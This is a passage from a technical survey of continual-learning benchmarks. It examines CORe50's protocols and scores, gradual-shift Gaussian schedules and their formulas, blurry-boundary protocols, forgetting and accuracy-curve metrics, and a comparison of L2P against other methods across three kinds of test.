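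A simple motion tracker then cropped each frame to a 128 × 128 pixel square around the object. The crop sometimes cuts off part of the object, and Lomonaco and Maltoni kept these errors because they consider them unavoidable in practice. This process produced 164,866 images.

In the standard task, the model must tell all 50 objects apart, so each of the five cups is a separate class. In an easier version, the model only has to identify the category. One network trained on all the training videos together reached 66% accuracy on the 50 objects and 78% on the ten categories.

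### Three protocols

Sessions 3, 7 and 10 form the test set, and the other eight are for training. Lomonaco and Maltoni tried to make the two groups equally difficult. They defined three ways of dividing the training videos into tasks, which they call batches.

- New instances (NI) has eight tasks. Each is one complete session with all 50 objects.
- New classes (NC) has nine tasks. The first contains ten objects and the others five each, and every object comes with all eight of its training videos.
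- New instances and classes (NIC) has 79 tasks. The first contains one video of each of ten objects, and every later task contains one video of each of five objects, which may be new or familiar.

In later papers, the domain-incremental version of CORe50 is the new-instances protocol, which produces an appearance shift. Mai and colleagues, for example, use it that way and treat the new-classes protocol, which produces a label shift, as class-incremental. The third protocol mixes the two shifts, and Lomonaco and Maltoni consider it the closest to many real applications.

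All three protocols use the same test set, which contains all 50 objects from the start. Under the new-classes protocol, early tests therefore include objects the model has never seen, so accuracy necessarily starts low. Lomonaco and Maltoni considered testing only on the objects seen so far, as Split CIFAR-100 does. They rejected this because the test would get harder with every task, making it difficult to see how much the model is learning. They also considered letting the model answer "unknown". They thought this was the most realistic option, but the results would depend on a confidence threshold, which complicates comparisons.

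### The original results

The table shows final accuracy in percent from CORe50's *Leaderboard* for one network, averaged over runs with different task orders. Cumulative training trains the network on the current task and all earlier ones, so by the last task it amounts to joint training.

| | New instances | New classes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 54.7 | 10.8 | 19.4 |
| EWC | 57.4 | 26.2 | 28.3 |
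| LwF | 59.4 | 27.6 | 28.9 |
| iCaRL | – | 43.6 | – |
| CWR | – | 42.3 | 29.6 |
| Cumulative training | 65.2 | 64.7 | 64.1 |

The rows for EWC, LwF and iCaRL come from early re-implementations that the maintainers describe as subject to change.

The unprotected network finishes only about ten points below cumulative training with new instances, but its final accuracy with new classes is 10.8%. The last five objects make up 10% of the test set, so the network has forgotten nearly everything else.

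CWR, short for "copy weights with re-init", is Lomonaco and Maltoni's own method. It keeps the lower layers of a pre-trained network fixed, trains fresh output weights for the objects in each task, and then copies those weights into a second set used only for prediction. New objects therefore cannot lower the scores of old ones, as they can in an ordinary output layer. This raises accuracy on new classes from 11% to 42%. When familiar objects also return, CWR averages their new weights with the old ones. Under that protocol it reaches 30%, less than half the cumulative score and hardly better than EWC or LwF.

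### Every session is a reminder of every object

The gap for new instances is small because all 50 objects are equally common in every session, so the output layer has no recent classes to become biased towards. The network can still forget what a cup looks like on grass or in dim light, but every session includes images of that cup.

*CVPR 2020 Continual Learning in Computer Vision Competition* (Lomonaco, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2020) compares 11 finalist teams and three baselines on CORe50. On the new-instances track, sequential fine-tuning, which has no protection against forgetting, scored 66%, and a simple form of replay that stored 20 pictures per task scored slightly less, at 64%. The organizers observe that this track has no dramatic shifts in the data. On another track, which supplied the videos one object at a time, fine-tuning scored 2%, the same as guessing among 50 objects.

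However, the small gap also depends on how the network is trained. Lomonaco and Maltoni started from a pre-trained network and carefully tuned the learning rate and the number of training steps. Mai and colleagues trained a network from scratch in a single pass over the same eight sessions, and sequential fine-tuning reached 14%, compared with 52% for joint training. That gap exaggerates the effect of forgetting, because joint training made 70 passes over the data and fine-tuning made one. LwF, which closed almost half the gap on the leaderboard, scored 11%, below fine-tuning, presumably because it preserves the outputs of an earlier copy of the network that had barely learned anything.

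The same experiments show that GDumb is a poor baseline for this kind of test. With 5,000 stored pictures, GDumb and experience replay scored about the same on new classes, at 28.1% and 27.5%. On new instances, GDumb scored only 11.2%, while replay scored 28.3%. GDumb balances its stored pictures by class but not by session. According to Mai and colleagues, the store therefore fills mostly with pictures from the latest sessions, which gives the network little variety to train on. They suggest storing a random sample of the whole stream instead. Without that change, beating GDumb on new instances is weak evidence that a method has learned from the earlier sessions.

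### What accuracy on unseen sessions measures

In CORe50's new-instances scenario, every test uses the same three held-out sessions, so the accuracy matrix has one column instead of one per task. The final score therefore depends both on how well the model retains what it learned from the eight training sessions and on how well it applies that to new backgrounds and lighting.

The final score doesn't show how much a model has forgotten from a particular training session. A model that finishes at 55% might still recognize every object in the first session and fail only in new surroundings, or it might have forgotten that session entirely and owe its score to the last one. Mai and colleagues therefore leave out forward and backward transfer for this test.

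The cumulative result gives an idea of how much the second ability matters. Even after training on all eight sessions together, the network misclassifies 35% of the test pictures, and these errors can't come from learning the sessions in sequence. Sequential fine-tuning raises the error rate by only about ten percentage points.

Unlike in a typical forgetting curve, average accuracy also rises during training. In the run-by-run results on the CORe50 website, sequential fine-tuning goes from 38.6% after one session to 54.7% after eight, as the network sees the objects in more surroundings. Individual runs are much less steady. The last session raised accuracy from 48% to 61% in one run and lowered it from 60% to 50% in another. Final scores range from 44% to 62% depending on the order of the sessions, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points, compared with 0.7 for cumulative training.

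These swings suggest that the network does forget, though the average doesn't show it. If the network retained everything, the order of the sessions would matter little by the end. Instead, the most recent session has a large influence, which probably helps when that session resembles the test sessions and hurts when it doesn't.

An experimenter could separate the two abilities by also setting aside some test pictures from every training session. *Residual SODAP* (2026) partly does this. It uses all 11 sessions as successive tasks, with the ten categories as classes, and splits the data 70/15/15, so it holds out no complete session. This measures retention better but no longer tests performance in new surroundings. The test may also be much easier. Consecutive frames are a twentieth of a second apart, so if the split is random, most test pictures have a nearly identical neighbour in the training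 set.

Changing the network can also move the score as much as forgetting does. Lomonaco and Maltoni found that enlarging the pictures to the size their network was designed for raised joint-training accuracy from 66% to 76%. They therefore advise judging a method by how far its accuracy is from that of cumulative training with the same network, rather than by its absolute score.

### Real videos in an artificial order

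CORe50 is more natural than Split CIFAR-100. Its lighting changes are real, hands partly cover the objects, and consecutive frames resemble each other as they would for a robot's camera. Lomonaco and Maltoni used this continuity to improve recognition by combining predictions over 40 to 50 neighbouring frames, or about two seconds of video.

Much of the rest is staged. The operator kept each object inside a marked area in the centre of the frame and filmed every object for the same length of time. One team in the 2020 competition used this centring to crop each picture to its middle 100 by 100 pixels, which made the object larger in the frame. The change from one session to the next is abrupt, and experimenters shuffle the sessions for each run, so the stream contains no trends such as days getting shorter or a cup gradually wearing out. Many experiments also discard the continuity of the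 video. Mai and colleagues, for instance, assume that examples within a task arrive in random order.

The protocol that mixes new and familiar objects also had a flawed random order, which introduced almost all 50 objects within the first 10 to 15 of the 79 tasks, so most of the stream was effectively a new-instances test. Lomonaco, Maltoni and Pellegrini (2019), in *Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning over Small Non-I.I.D. Batches*, replaced this protocol with NICv2, which spreads the objects' first appearances much more evenly and comes in versions with 79, 196 and 391 tasks. In the longest version, every task after the first is a single video of one object, as if a person were showing things to a robot one at a time.

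Such short tasks caused problems with batch normalization, which many image networks use to rescale their internal signals by the average and spread of the current small batch of pictures. When all of those pictures show the same object, these statistics are unrepresentative, and even the best method remained below 17%. Lomonaco and colleagues then switched to a variant that relies more on long-run statistics. Their method AR1*, which combines an improved CWR with limits on changes to important parameters, finished between 55% and 65%, depending on the number of tasks. Cumulative training reached about 85%. EWC, LwF and sequential fine-tuning did fairly well with 79 tasks but failed to learn with 391.

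However, cumulative training, which retrains from scratch after each of the 391 tasks, took 47 hours, including testing, and required storing 4.7 gigabytes of images. AR1* took 40 minutes and stored no images.

### Other videos and other kinds of domain

Several other datasets allow domain-incremental tests, but the word "domain" means something different in each.

| Dataset | Classes | Domains | What distinguishes the domains |
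|---|---|---|---|
| CORe50 | 50 objects | 11 sessions | Background, light and holding hand |
| iCubWorld-Transformations | 150 objects | 6 sessions | Separate recordings of hand-held objects |
| OpenLORIS-Object | 69 objects | 7 sessions | Separate recordings by a moving camera |
| DomainNet | 345 categories | 6 styles | Photographs, paintings, sketches and other kinds of picture |
| Office-Home | 65 categories | 4 styles | Art, clip art, product pictures and photographs |
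| NS-MiniImageNet | 100 categories | 10 levels | Strength of added noise, blur or occlusion |

The figures for the two other video datasets come from *Online Continual Learning on Sequences* (Parisi and Lomonaco, 2020). Both datasets have more objects than CORe50 but fewer sessions, none of them outdoors. Parisi and Lomonaco suggest testing methods on all three. Stream-51, another video benchmark, has 51 classes and also tests whether a model can detect when an object belongs to a class it wasn't trained on.

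The cleaned version of DomainNet used in *Addressing Imbalanced Domain-Incremental Learning through Dual-Balance Collaborative Experts* (2025) contains about 600,000 pictures. Its styles include infographics and quick doodles, so a crab can look completely different from one task to the next. That change is much larger than moving a cup outdoors, but the order of the styles is arbitrary because it doesn't match any sequence a camera would record.

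DomainNet can be used to measure forgetting because each style has its own test pictures. In *Drift-adaptive Representation Preservation for Domain-Incremental Learning*, Kong, Oh and Shin (2026) fine-tuned DINOv2, a large pre-trained image network, on one style after another. They found that forgetting was much greater for some styles than for others, and that the training order alone did not explain the difference. They could not have found this with a single test set of unseen sessions, as in CORe50.

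Mai and colleagues created NS-MiniImageNet by degrading ordinary photographs. Noise, blur and occlusion each have a separate stream, in which the strength increases by a constant amount from one task to the next. The experimenter can therefore control the size of each change exactly, and every level has its own test set. All the methods they compared showed some forward transfer, meaning that training on earlier levels helped with later ones. The blur stream is of limited use because even joint training reached only 12%. The changes are also simpler than real ones. A new room alters the background, the shadows and the angle of the light together, while each stream varies only one kind of damage, which steadily gets worse.

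### Results from 2025 and 2026

CORe50 is still used regularly. *Representation Finetuning for Continual Learning* (2026), for example, uses it as one of four domain-incremental tests, along with DomainNet, Office-Home and the deepfake-detection benchmark CDDB. Most methods now start from a large pre-trained network, and their scores are high.

In *Robust Embodied Perception in Dynamic Environments via Disentangled Weight Fusion*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare a dozen methods that they say all use CLIP, a network pre-trained on captioned pictures. Final accuracy on CORe50 ranges from 74.8% to 94.5%. An earlier method, DUCT, scores highest, their own method is second at 93.6%, and L2P reaches 87.9% without storing pictures. The best team in the 2020 competition had already reached 95% on new instances, using a network pre-trained on ImageNet and a small store of old pictures. The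 protocols differ in detail, but this version of the test has left pre-trained networks little room for improvement since 2020.

SimpleCIL, which uses a frozen encoder and assigns each picture to the class with the nearest average features, scores lowest in the comparison. The best methods score almost 20 points higher, which suggests that they learn more from the stream, though some of the gain may come from a better classifier. One finalist in the competition that Lomonaco and colleagues describe also froze its encoder, but trained a standard linear classifier on the features in a single pass, with a small store of old examples. It reached 84% on new instances in about three minutes.

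It is not entirely clear what the scores in the comparison measure. Guo and colleagues state that they test on three unseen sessions, but they also define accuracy as covering all the domains seen so far. The numbers fit the first description better, because every method's final accuracy is higher than its average over the stream, as expected if each new session helps the model with the same unfamiliar test pictures. Kong and colleagues also define accuracy over the domains seen so far, and *Residual SODAP* holds out no session at all. Before comparing CORe50 scores from different papers, it is worth checking whether the test pictures come from sessions in the training stream.

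Training from scratch in a single pass leaves much more room for improvement. In Khawand and Colliaux's test on new instances with 10,000 stored pictures, experience replay scored 33.8% with their optimizer and 30.0% with the ordinary one. The best result was 36.8%, from MIR, a form of replay that selects the stored pictures whose errors the next update would increase most. Joint training reached 51.7%. Their scores for the ordinary optimizer are identical to those of Mai and colleagues, so differences between the two laboratories may account for part of the gain. On new classes, Khawand and Colliaux ran both versions themselves, and their optimizer improved replay by a similar amount, from 28.9% to 32.2%. Their results for NS-MiniImageNet are less reliable, because the replay scores with the new optimizer are identical for noise and occlusion at all three store sizes, probably because of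 a copying error in one set.

The ranking of methods can also change on object videos when the test is class-incremental. *CIFNet* (2025) compares methods on two photo collections, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, and on the CORe50 videos, adding five or ten classes at a time. Several methods that did well on the photos lost accuracy on CORe50, where the paper's own method had the highest average. On CIFAR-100, the highest average came from TagFex, which keeps adapting its pre-trained network, while CIFNet leaves its network frozen. A ranking on split photo collections is therefore an unreliable guide to how methods will perform on object videos, even when both tests add classes in the same way.

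## Gradual-shift tests generated by a Gaussian schedule

In Split CIFAR-100 and CORe50, the data changes abruptly from one task to the next. Some methods use these jumps, which the experimenter announces or the method detects in the data. A gradual-shift test removes the jumps. Each class becomes more common, peaks and then becomes rare again as other classes replace it.

In *Encoders and Ensembles for Task-Free Continual Learning*, Shanahan, Kaplanis and Mitrović (2021) used a Gaussian schedule to build gradual-shift tests from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also ran ordinary split versions of all three datasets, so the same images appear in both kinds of stream.

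### Building the stream

The CIFAR-100 version works as follows.

1. Arrange the 100 classes in a sequence.
2. Give each class a bell curve over the 1,000 batches of training. Every curve has height 1 and width 50 (its standard deviation, in batches), and the peaks are evenly spaced.
3. Divide the 1,000 batches into 200 micro-tasks of five batches each.
4. For each micro-task, draw a random set of classes. The height of a class's curve at that time is the probability that the set includes it.
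5. Fill the five batches with 240 training pictures chosen at random from the classes in the set.
6. At the end, test the model on all 100 classes, with every class as a possible answer.

The setting is task-free, so the model gets no signal when a micro-task ends.

The model trains on 48,000 pictures drawn from a training set of 50,000. Shanahan and colleagues describe this as a single pass, but it resembles one only in the number of pictures. Each batch is a fresh random draw, so some pictures appear several times and, if the draws are independent, nearly 40% never appear.

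### An error in the printed formula

The paper gives the probability of class $C_i$ at batch $B$ as

$$P(C_i \mid B) = h\, e^{-\frac{(B-10i)}{2w^2}}$$

with $h = 1$ and $w = 50$. This cannot be the formula for a bell curve, because the distance from the centre, $B - 10i$, is not squared. As printed, the values fall steadily during training, from 1.22 at most to 0.82 at least. Nearly every class would be in nearly every micro-task, and some probabilities would exceed 1.

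The centres are also wrong for the smaller datasets. Centres at $10i$ suit 100 classes, whose peaks then fall at batches 10, 20 and so on up to 1,000. With ten classes, all the peaks would fall within the first 100 batches. By batch 300, even the last class would have a probability of only 0.03%, leaving 700 batches with almost nothing to draw from. Shanahan and colleagues write that the ten peaks are evenly spread over training and that the curves overlap, which requires centres about 100 batches apart. A version that fits their description for any number of classes $m$ is

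$$P(C_i \mid B) = \exp\left(-\frac{(B-\mu_i)^2}{2w^2}\right), \qquad \mu_i = \frac{1000}{m}\,i$$

The probability is then 100% at the peak, 61% 50 batches away, 14% at 100 and 1% at 150. Centres all shifted by half a step would fit the description equally well. The instructions for Shanahan's released code, *Continual learning with pre-trained encoders and ensembles of classifiers*, mention a setting that switches between benchmarks, but their only examples are split versions. Anyone who reruns the Gaussian test should therefore report the centres they used.

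### What a micro-task contains

The expected number of classes in a micro-task is the sum of all the curves at that moment. Away from the ends of the stream, this is close to the area under one curve divided by the distance between peaks:

$$\frac{50\sqrt{2\pi}}{10} \approx 12.5 \text{ for 100 classes}, \qquad \frac{50\sqrt{2\pi}}{100} \approx 1.25 \text{ for ten classes}$$

Gaussian schedules can produce quite different streams. With 100 classes, each micro-task contains about a dozen classes, and the set changes slightly from one micro-task to the next. With ten classes, most micro-tasks contain only one class.

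Shanahan and colleagues do not specify how they draw the sets. If the draw for each class is independent, about 60% of the 200 micro-tasks in the ten-class version contain a single class, about a third contain two or more, and roughly 15 contain none. The paper does not explain what happens when a micro-task has no classes. The model might see 240 pictures of cats, then 240 of dogs, then cats again, so the change is gradual only when averaged over many micro-tasks.

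This may be one reason results on the ten-class version vary so much. The standard deviation of the method's final accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 9.5 points over 20 runs, compared with 0.4 on the version split into five tasks.

The number of classes per micro-task also determines which classes the model can compare directly. In Split CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, each class shares its task with nine others, so the network may never train on lions and leopards together. In the 100-class Gaussian stream, two classes share at least one micro-task on average if they are up to about 17 places apart in the sequence, so a class in the middle appears alongside about 34 others. The gradual test therefore removes task boundaries and also trains the model on many more of the distinctions it needs at the end.

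### Task shares that add up to one

A second version of the schedule avoids empty micro-tasks. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, built it for graphs, which are networks of linked items such as research papers that cite one another. The model learns to classify each item, for example by a paper's subject. Each task consists of two classes, and the model never learns which task an item belongs to. The share of task $k$ in batch $t$ is

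$$\alpha_k(t) = \frac{g_k(t)}{g_1(t) + \dots + g_K(t)}, \qquad g_k(t) = e^{-(t-\mu_k)^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

where $K$ is the number of tasks, $\mu_k$ is the centre of the task's curve and $\sigma$ is the width. The numerator $g_k$ is the same bell curve as before. Dividing by the sum of all the curves makes the shares add up to one, so there is always something to fill the batch. The result is a special case of the general mixture formula of van de Ven and colleagues.

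Suppose the centres are 100 batches apart and the width is 50. At a task's peak, its own curve has height 1 and its two neighbours' curves have height 0.135, so its share is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 2(0.135)} \approx 0.79$$

and each neighbour has about 11%. Halfway to the next peak, two curves have height 0.607 and the next two have 0.011, so each of the two main tasks has

$$\frac{0.607}{2(0.607) + 2(0.011)} \approx 0.49$$

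To fill a batch of ten items, Sun and colleagues multiply each task's share by ten, round down, and give the remaining places to the tasks whose shares were rounded down the most. At a task's peak, the batch has eight items from that task and one from each neighbour. Halfway between two peaks, it has five items from each of the two tasks.

Because of the rounding, even extremely wide curves would not produce a uniform mix of many tasks at this batch size. One of DRIFT's datasets has 35 tasks. If every task had a share of about 3%, all the shares would round down to zero, and the ten places in the batch would go to the ten tasks with the largest shares. These are always the tasks with the nearest centres, so the other 25 would be missing. Drawing each item at random according to the shares would avoid this problem.

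### From hard switches to a uniform mix

The main advantage of the normalised formula is that a single number, the width, controls how abruptly the stream changes. The table shows the effect of different widths in the middle of a long stream, with centres 100 batches apart.

| Width in batches | Largest share at a peak | Largest share halfway between peaks | Time with no task above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
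| 10 | 100% | 50% | 2% |
| 25 | 99.9% | 50% | 14% |
| 50 | 79% | 49% | 67% |
| 100 | 40% | 35% | 100% |
| 200 | 20% | 19% | 100% |

At a width of 10, the stream is almost the same as one with task boundaries, because the main task's share falls from 95% to 5% within about six batches. With ten tasks and a width of 1,000, every task keeps a share between 7% and 12% throughout, which is close to the random mixture used in joint training.

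The changeover gets longer faster than the width does. If $\Delta$ is the distance between two neighbouring centres and $x$ is the number of batches left before the midpoint between them, the ratio of the two tasks' shares is

$$\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_{k+1}} = e^{\Delta x / \sigma^2}$$

Doubling the width makes the changeover four times as long, because the formula squares the width. The length also depends on the distance between the centres, so a width means little without that distance.

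DRIFT has an overlap index to measure how mixed a stream is:

$$\mathcal{O} = \frac{\text{number of batches in which } \max_k \alpha_k(t) < \tau}{\text{number of all batches}}$$

The index is the fraction of the stream in which no task's share reaches the threshold $\tau$. The last column of the table gives this index for $\tau = 0.75$, apart from small effects at the ends of the stream.

In DRIFT, a width of 20 batches gives an index of 0.92 on CoraFull, a network of research papers, but 0.11 on RomanEmpire, a network of words from a Wikipedia article. CoraFull's tasks have about 570 items each, compared with about 2,500 for RomanEmpire, so a curve of the same width covers many more tasks. Comparing the two datasets at equal width would therefore be misleading.

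The index depends on the threshold $\tau$, which DRIFT's definition leaves open. In the stream with a width of 50, the index is about 2% at a threshold of 0.5, 23% at 0.6, 67% at 0.75 and 100% at 0.8. An index of 0.9 therefore doesn't describe a stream unless the threshold is also given. Sun and colleagues also say in one place that their main experiments use an intermediate amount of overlap, and in another that all four datasets are in the high-overlap range. By their index, the main settings range at least from 0.31 on RomanEmpire to 0.92 on CoraFull.

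A very narrow curve does not exactly reproduce an ordinary sequence of tasks either, unless the tasks are equally long. DRIFT places each centre in the middle of the period that the task would occupy in an ordinary stream. If three tasks have enough data for 100, 20 and 100 batches, their centres are at batches 50, 110 and 170. As the width shrinks, the stream switches halfway between the centres, at 80 and 140, instead of at 100 and 120. The short task gets 60 batches, so its data appears three times, while a fifth of the first task's data never appears. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by constructing the hard-switch version separately, but their hard and gradual streams may therefore also differ in how much of each task's data the model is trained on.

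### Other ways to blur a boundary

The Gaussian schedule is one of several ways to make tasks overlap. Shanahan and colleagues list three earlier papers with similar benchmarks, by Zeno and others (2018), Rao and others (2019) and Lee and others (2020). Rao and colleagues trained a network to group MNIST digits without labels while the mix of digits shifted gradually. They did not report accuracy for supervised learning on that stream, and they allowed more than one pass over the data. Sun and colleagues make task-free streams from fixed datasets, using a method they say was inspired by Chrysakis and Moens (2023).

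Some protocols keep the tasks and move only part of the data between them. In the i-Blurry protocol of Koh and colleagues (2022), some classes belong to a single task and others occur in several, with the same number of each kind in every task. Moon, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Online Class Incremental Learning on Stochastic Blurry Task Boundary*, considered this too regular. They compared it with a year of search-volume data from Naver, a South Korean search engine, in which topics come and go unpredictably.

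Their version, Si-Blurry, assigns classes to tasks at random, so the number of classes varies from task to task. In their main experiments, half the classes are "disjoint", meaning that each appears in only one task. The other half are "blurry", and 10% of their pictures are scattered at random over all the tasks. On CIFAR-100, this moves at most 2,500 of the 50,000 training pictures, or 5%. The rest stay in their original tasks, so the data still changes a lot from one task to the next.

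For some methods, the irregular class counts seem to matter more than the scattering. DualPrompt's final accuracy on CIFAR-100 averaged 64.9% under i-Blurry and 56.8% under Si-Blurry, where it ranged from 53.7% to 61.7% over five runs. CLIB, a replay method with 2,000 stored images, scored 72.1% under both.

DRIFT includes two simpler alternatives. Boundary-local mixing pools the last five batches of one task with the first five of the next and redistributes them, leaving the rest of the stream unmixed. Global mixing reserves 10% or 30% of every task's data and spreads it over the whole stream. Some examples of every class are then always present, which is realistic for common objects but removes much of the need for the model to remember earlier classes.

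In *Learning Representations on the Unit Sphere*, Michel, Negrel and colleagues (2023) blur the boundaries between tasks in an ordinary split stream by shuffling it locally. They put all the pictures in a queue, task by task. At each step they draw a position from a half-normal distribution, the right half of a bell curve, and remove the picture at that position. Most draws fall near the front, so the stream roughly keeps its original order. Each picture appears exactly once, which makes this a true single pass, unlike Shanahan and colleagues' stream.

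The resulting curves are lopsided because old classes fade out more slowly than new ones fade in. Michel and colleagues use a scale of 1,500, so almost no picture appears more than 4,500 places early. But a picture that reaches the front of the queue has only about a 1 in 1,900 chance of being drawn at each step, so it may wait for thousands of steps.

They also use the same scale for every dataset, although the tasks differ in length. The scale equals 15% of a task's length on CIFAR-10 with five tasks, 30% on CIFAR-100 with ten, and 150% on Tiny ImageNet with 100. The CIFAR-10 stream therefore has long unmixed stretches with blurred boundaries between them, while the Tiny ImageNet stream continuously blends several tasks.

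### Scores that need no boundaries

Final average accuracy works as usual on these streams, because it requires only a test set for each class. Forgetting is harder to define, since the ordinary measure compares accuracies at the ends of tasks. Shanahan and colleagues instead measure accuracy on every class after every batch and define generalised forgetting as

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_t\left(a_t^i - a_n^i\right)$$

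where $m$ is the number of classes, $a_t^i$ is the accuracy on class $i$ after batch $t$, and $n$ is the last batch. Suppose accuracy on cats peaks at 90% and ends at 60%, accuracy on dogs falls from 80% to 70%, and accuracy on frogs is highest at the end. The three drops are 30, 10 and 0 points, and generalised forgetting is their mean, about 13 points.

DRIFT makes the same calculation per task instead of per class. Its tables show the result with a minus sign, so a larger drop appears as a more negative number.

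Generalised forgetting is not directly comparable with the forgetting scores of a split benchmark. Shanahan and colleagues call it a strict upper bound on forgetting measured task by task, because it uses each class's peak accuracy over all batches. The bound holds if both measures average over the same tasks. But the standard definition by Chaudhry and colleagues leaves out the last task, which the model has had no time to forget. If a model learns cats perfectly, then learns dogs perfectly and forgets cats completely, the standard measure gives 100 points and generalised forgetting gives 50.

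Searching every batch for the peak can also exaggerate what the model had learned. After several batches containing only cats, a model may label almost every picture "cat". Its accuracy on cats is then close to 100%, though it hasn't learned to distinguish cats from other classes. When other classes return and it stops doing this, generalised forgetting records a large loss. The ten-class Gaussian stream is especially prone to this problem because it has many single-class micro-tasks.

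*Online Boundary-Free Continual Learning by Scheduled Data Prior* proposes a measure of forgetting based on information theory, because the usual measure is hard to apply without task boundaries.

The other common score is the area under the accuracy curve. It comes from the i-Blurry paper, and its purpose is to evaluate a model that people use while it is still learning. The experimenter tests the model at regular intervals and averages the results:

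$$A_{\text{AUC}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\bar{A}(j\Delta)$$

Here $M$ is the number of tests, $\Delta$ is now the number of batches between tests, and $\bar{A}$ is the average accuracy at each test.

This average can differ greatly from the final score. In Moon and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, a linear classifier on a frozen network averaged 49.7% over the stream but finished at only 23.1%. Rainbow Memory, a replay method, averaged 53.3% and finished at 65.5% with 2,000 stored images. The linear classifier would have been nearly as accurate as Rainbow Memory for someone who used it throughout the stream, but far less accurate for someone who deployed it at the end.

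Papers also differ in which classes they include. Moon and colleagues test only on classes that have already appeared, so the early tests have fewer possible answers. Sun and colleagues test on all the tasks from the beginning, including those that the model hasn't seen. This puts a low ceiling on the score. With $K$ equally long tasks and hard switches, a model that learned each task instantly and never forgot anything would still average only

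$$\frac{K+1}{2K}$$

if it got every example from a future task wrong. For 35 tasks, that is 51%. DRIFT nevertheless compares these averages with the final accuracy of a model trained on all the data at once, so part of the gap between them is unavoidable and has nothing to do with forgetting.

Widening the curves can raise the area score even if the model retains no more, because later classes appear earlier in the stream and the model starts getting them right sooner. Final accuracy is the safer measure of retention when an experimenter varies the width.

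### Testing methods that depend on boundaries

A gradual-shift test is particularly useful for showing whether a method can work without task boundaries, because the classes blend smoothly and there is no correct moment of change to detect. If the task labels are merely hidden in an ordinary split stream, a method might still find the boundaries by watching for a sudden rise in its error. Shanahan and colleagues point out that several supposedly task-free methods do this, and so still rely on the data distribution staying the same between jumps.

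OCM, a replay method that needs to know when the task changes, was the best of the methods Michel and colleagues compared on ordinary Split CIFAR-10. With 1,000 stored pictures it scored 72.6%, but it fell to 52.0% when they blurred the boundaries between tasks. Plain experience replay, which doesn't use boundaries, rose slightly from 59.0% to 61.7%. GDumb scored 41.4% both times, as expected of a method that ignores the order of the stream.

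Part of OCM's loss may come from how Michel and colleagues adapted it. They signalled a new task whenever a new class appeared, provided that at least 100 batches had passed since the last change. In a blurred stream, a few images of a new class arrive long before the class becomes common, so the signal often comes too early, and they acknowledge that the rule can detect too many tasks. OCM lost only about two points on CIFAR-100, and DER++, adapted with the same rule, gained two points on CIFAR-10. OCM's drop is therefore evidence that it is sensitive to badly timed signals, and a better detector might recover some of the loss.

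Such a comparison supports a conclusion about boundaries only if both streams use the same pictures, network and stored data, as they do here. A low score on a Gaussian stream alone does not show that a method needs boundaries. The method may score just as badly on the split version, or the uneven class counts in each batch may be lowering its score.

### What the schedule leaves unchanged

The standard Gaussian schedule makes smooth transitions but produces only a label shift. Pictures of cats, for example, come from the same fixed collection throughout, so a model with a frozen encoder never has to learn a new appearance for cats and only has to retain their label. The test does not measure how well a model handles a new camera or a change of season.

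The tasks in the formula don't have to be classes. They could be the recording sessions of CORe50, and the appearance of the pictures in the stream would then shift gradually. But blending two sessions differs from gradually changing the conditions. Halfway between a bright session and a dark one, half the pictures in the batch would be bright and half dark, with none taken at dusk. NS-MiniImageNet comes closer to a gradual change in conditions because it adds noise or blur in small steps, although there are boundaries between the steps.

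Each class also has only one peak. In the 100-class stream, the first class has practically disappeared by batch 160, so the model must remember it for the remaining 840 batches without seeing it again. Many things, such as winter coats and Christmas trees, come back, and a useful system could relearn them quickly. The standard schedule cannot measure this relearning, so *Online Boundary-Free Continual Learning by Scheduled Data Prior* adds a periodic version in which the distribution repeats.

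The curves are also unusually regular, with the same width for every class and evenly spaced peaks, whereas the search data that motivated Si-Blurry has sudden spikes and long quiet periods. Sun and colleagues say that their Gaussian streams leave out abrupt shifts, recurring patterns and changes in the links between items, and they suggest collecting streams from systems that change naturally.

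## The same methods run on all three kinds of test

Scores on Split CIFAR-100, CORe50 and Gaussian streams usually come from different papers, with different networks and amounts of training. Measuring how much the choice of test matters requires running the same methods on all three. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) came close in *Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning*, which introduced L2P, the prompt method that preceded their DualPrompt.

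### One pre-trained network on three streams

Every method in the comparison starts from the same large pre-trained image network. L2P's pool contains ten prompts, each with a "key". For each picture, L2P selects the five prompts whose keys best match the frozen network's features for that picture. The prompts add about 0.05% to the number of parameters. L2P doesn't need task boundaries, so it can run on a Gaussian stream without modification.

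The table shows final accuracy in percent. GDumb, experience replay and DER++ store 50 pictures per class, while EWC and L2P store none.

| | Split CIFAR-100 | CORe50, new instances | Gaussian CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 47.01 | 74.82 | 63.04 |
| L2P | 83.83 | 78.33 | 88.34 |
| GDumb | 81.67 | 74.92 | 81.67 |
| Experience replay | 82.53 | 80.10 | 82.63 |
| DER++ | 83.94 | 79.70 | 85.24 |
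| Joint training | 90.85 | 82.15 | 90.85 |
| Gap between EWC and joint training | 43.84 | 7.33 | 27.81 |
| Share of that gap closed by L2P | 84% | 48% | 91% |

The last row divides L2P's lead over EWC by the gap. For Split CIFAR-100, this is

$$\frac{83.83 - 47.01}{90.85 - 47.01} = 0.84$$

Sequential fine-tuning would be a better starting point than EWC, because EWC already protects somewhat against forgetting. However, Wang and colleagues report fine-tuning only for the class-incremental tests. On Split CIFAR-100, it scored 33.6%. EWC closes 23% of the gap between that score and joint training, and L2P closes 88%.

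### What a narrow gap does to a ranking

On CORe50, only 7 points separate EWC from joint training, and all the other methods score between the two. Every session shows all 50 objects, which limits forgetting. The test sessions are also new even to the jointly trained network, which gets 18% of the pictures wrong.

A small difference in accuracy therefore changes the share much more on CORe50, where one point is 14% of the gap, than on Split CIFAR-100, where it is 2%. If EWC had scored one standard deviation (0.6 points) higher on CORe50, L2P's share would have dropped from 48% to 43%. The same change on Split CIFAR-100 would have moved L2P's share by about 0.1 percentage points.

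The ranking of similar methods also becomes unreliable. DER++ beats plain experience replay by 1.4 points on Split CIFAR-100 and by 2.6 on the Gaussian stream, but loses to it by 0.4 on CORe50. The CORe50 difference is smaller than the standard deviation of either score over the three runs, so it is weak evidence that plain replay is better on object videos. L2P's lead over EWC is more secure because it is nearly six times EWC's standard deviation.

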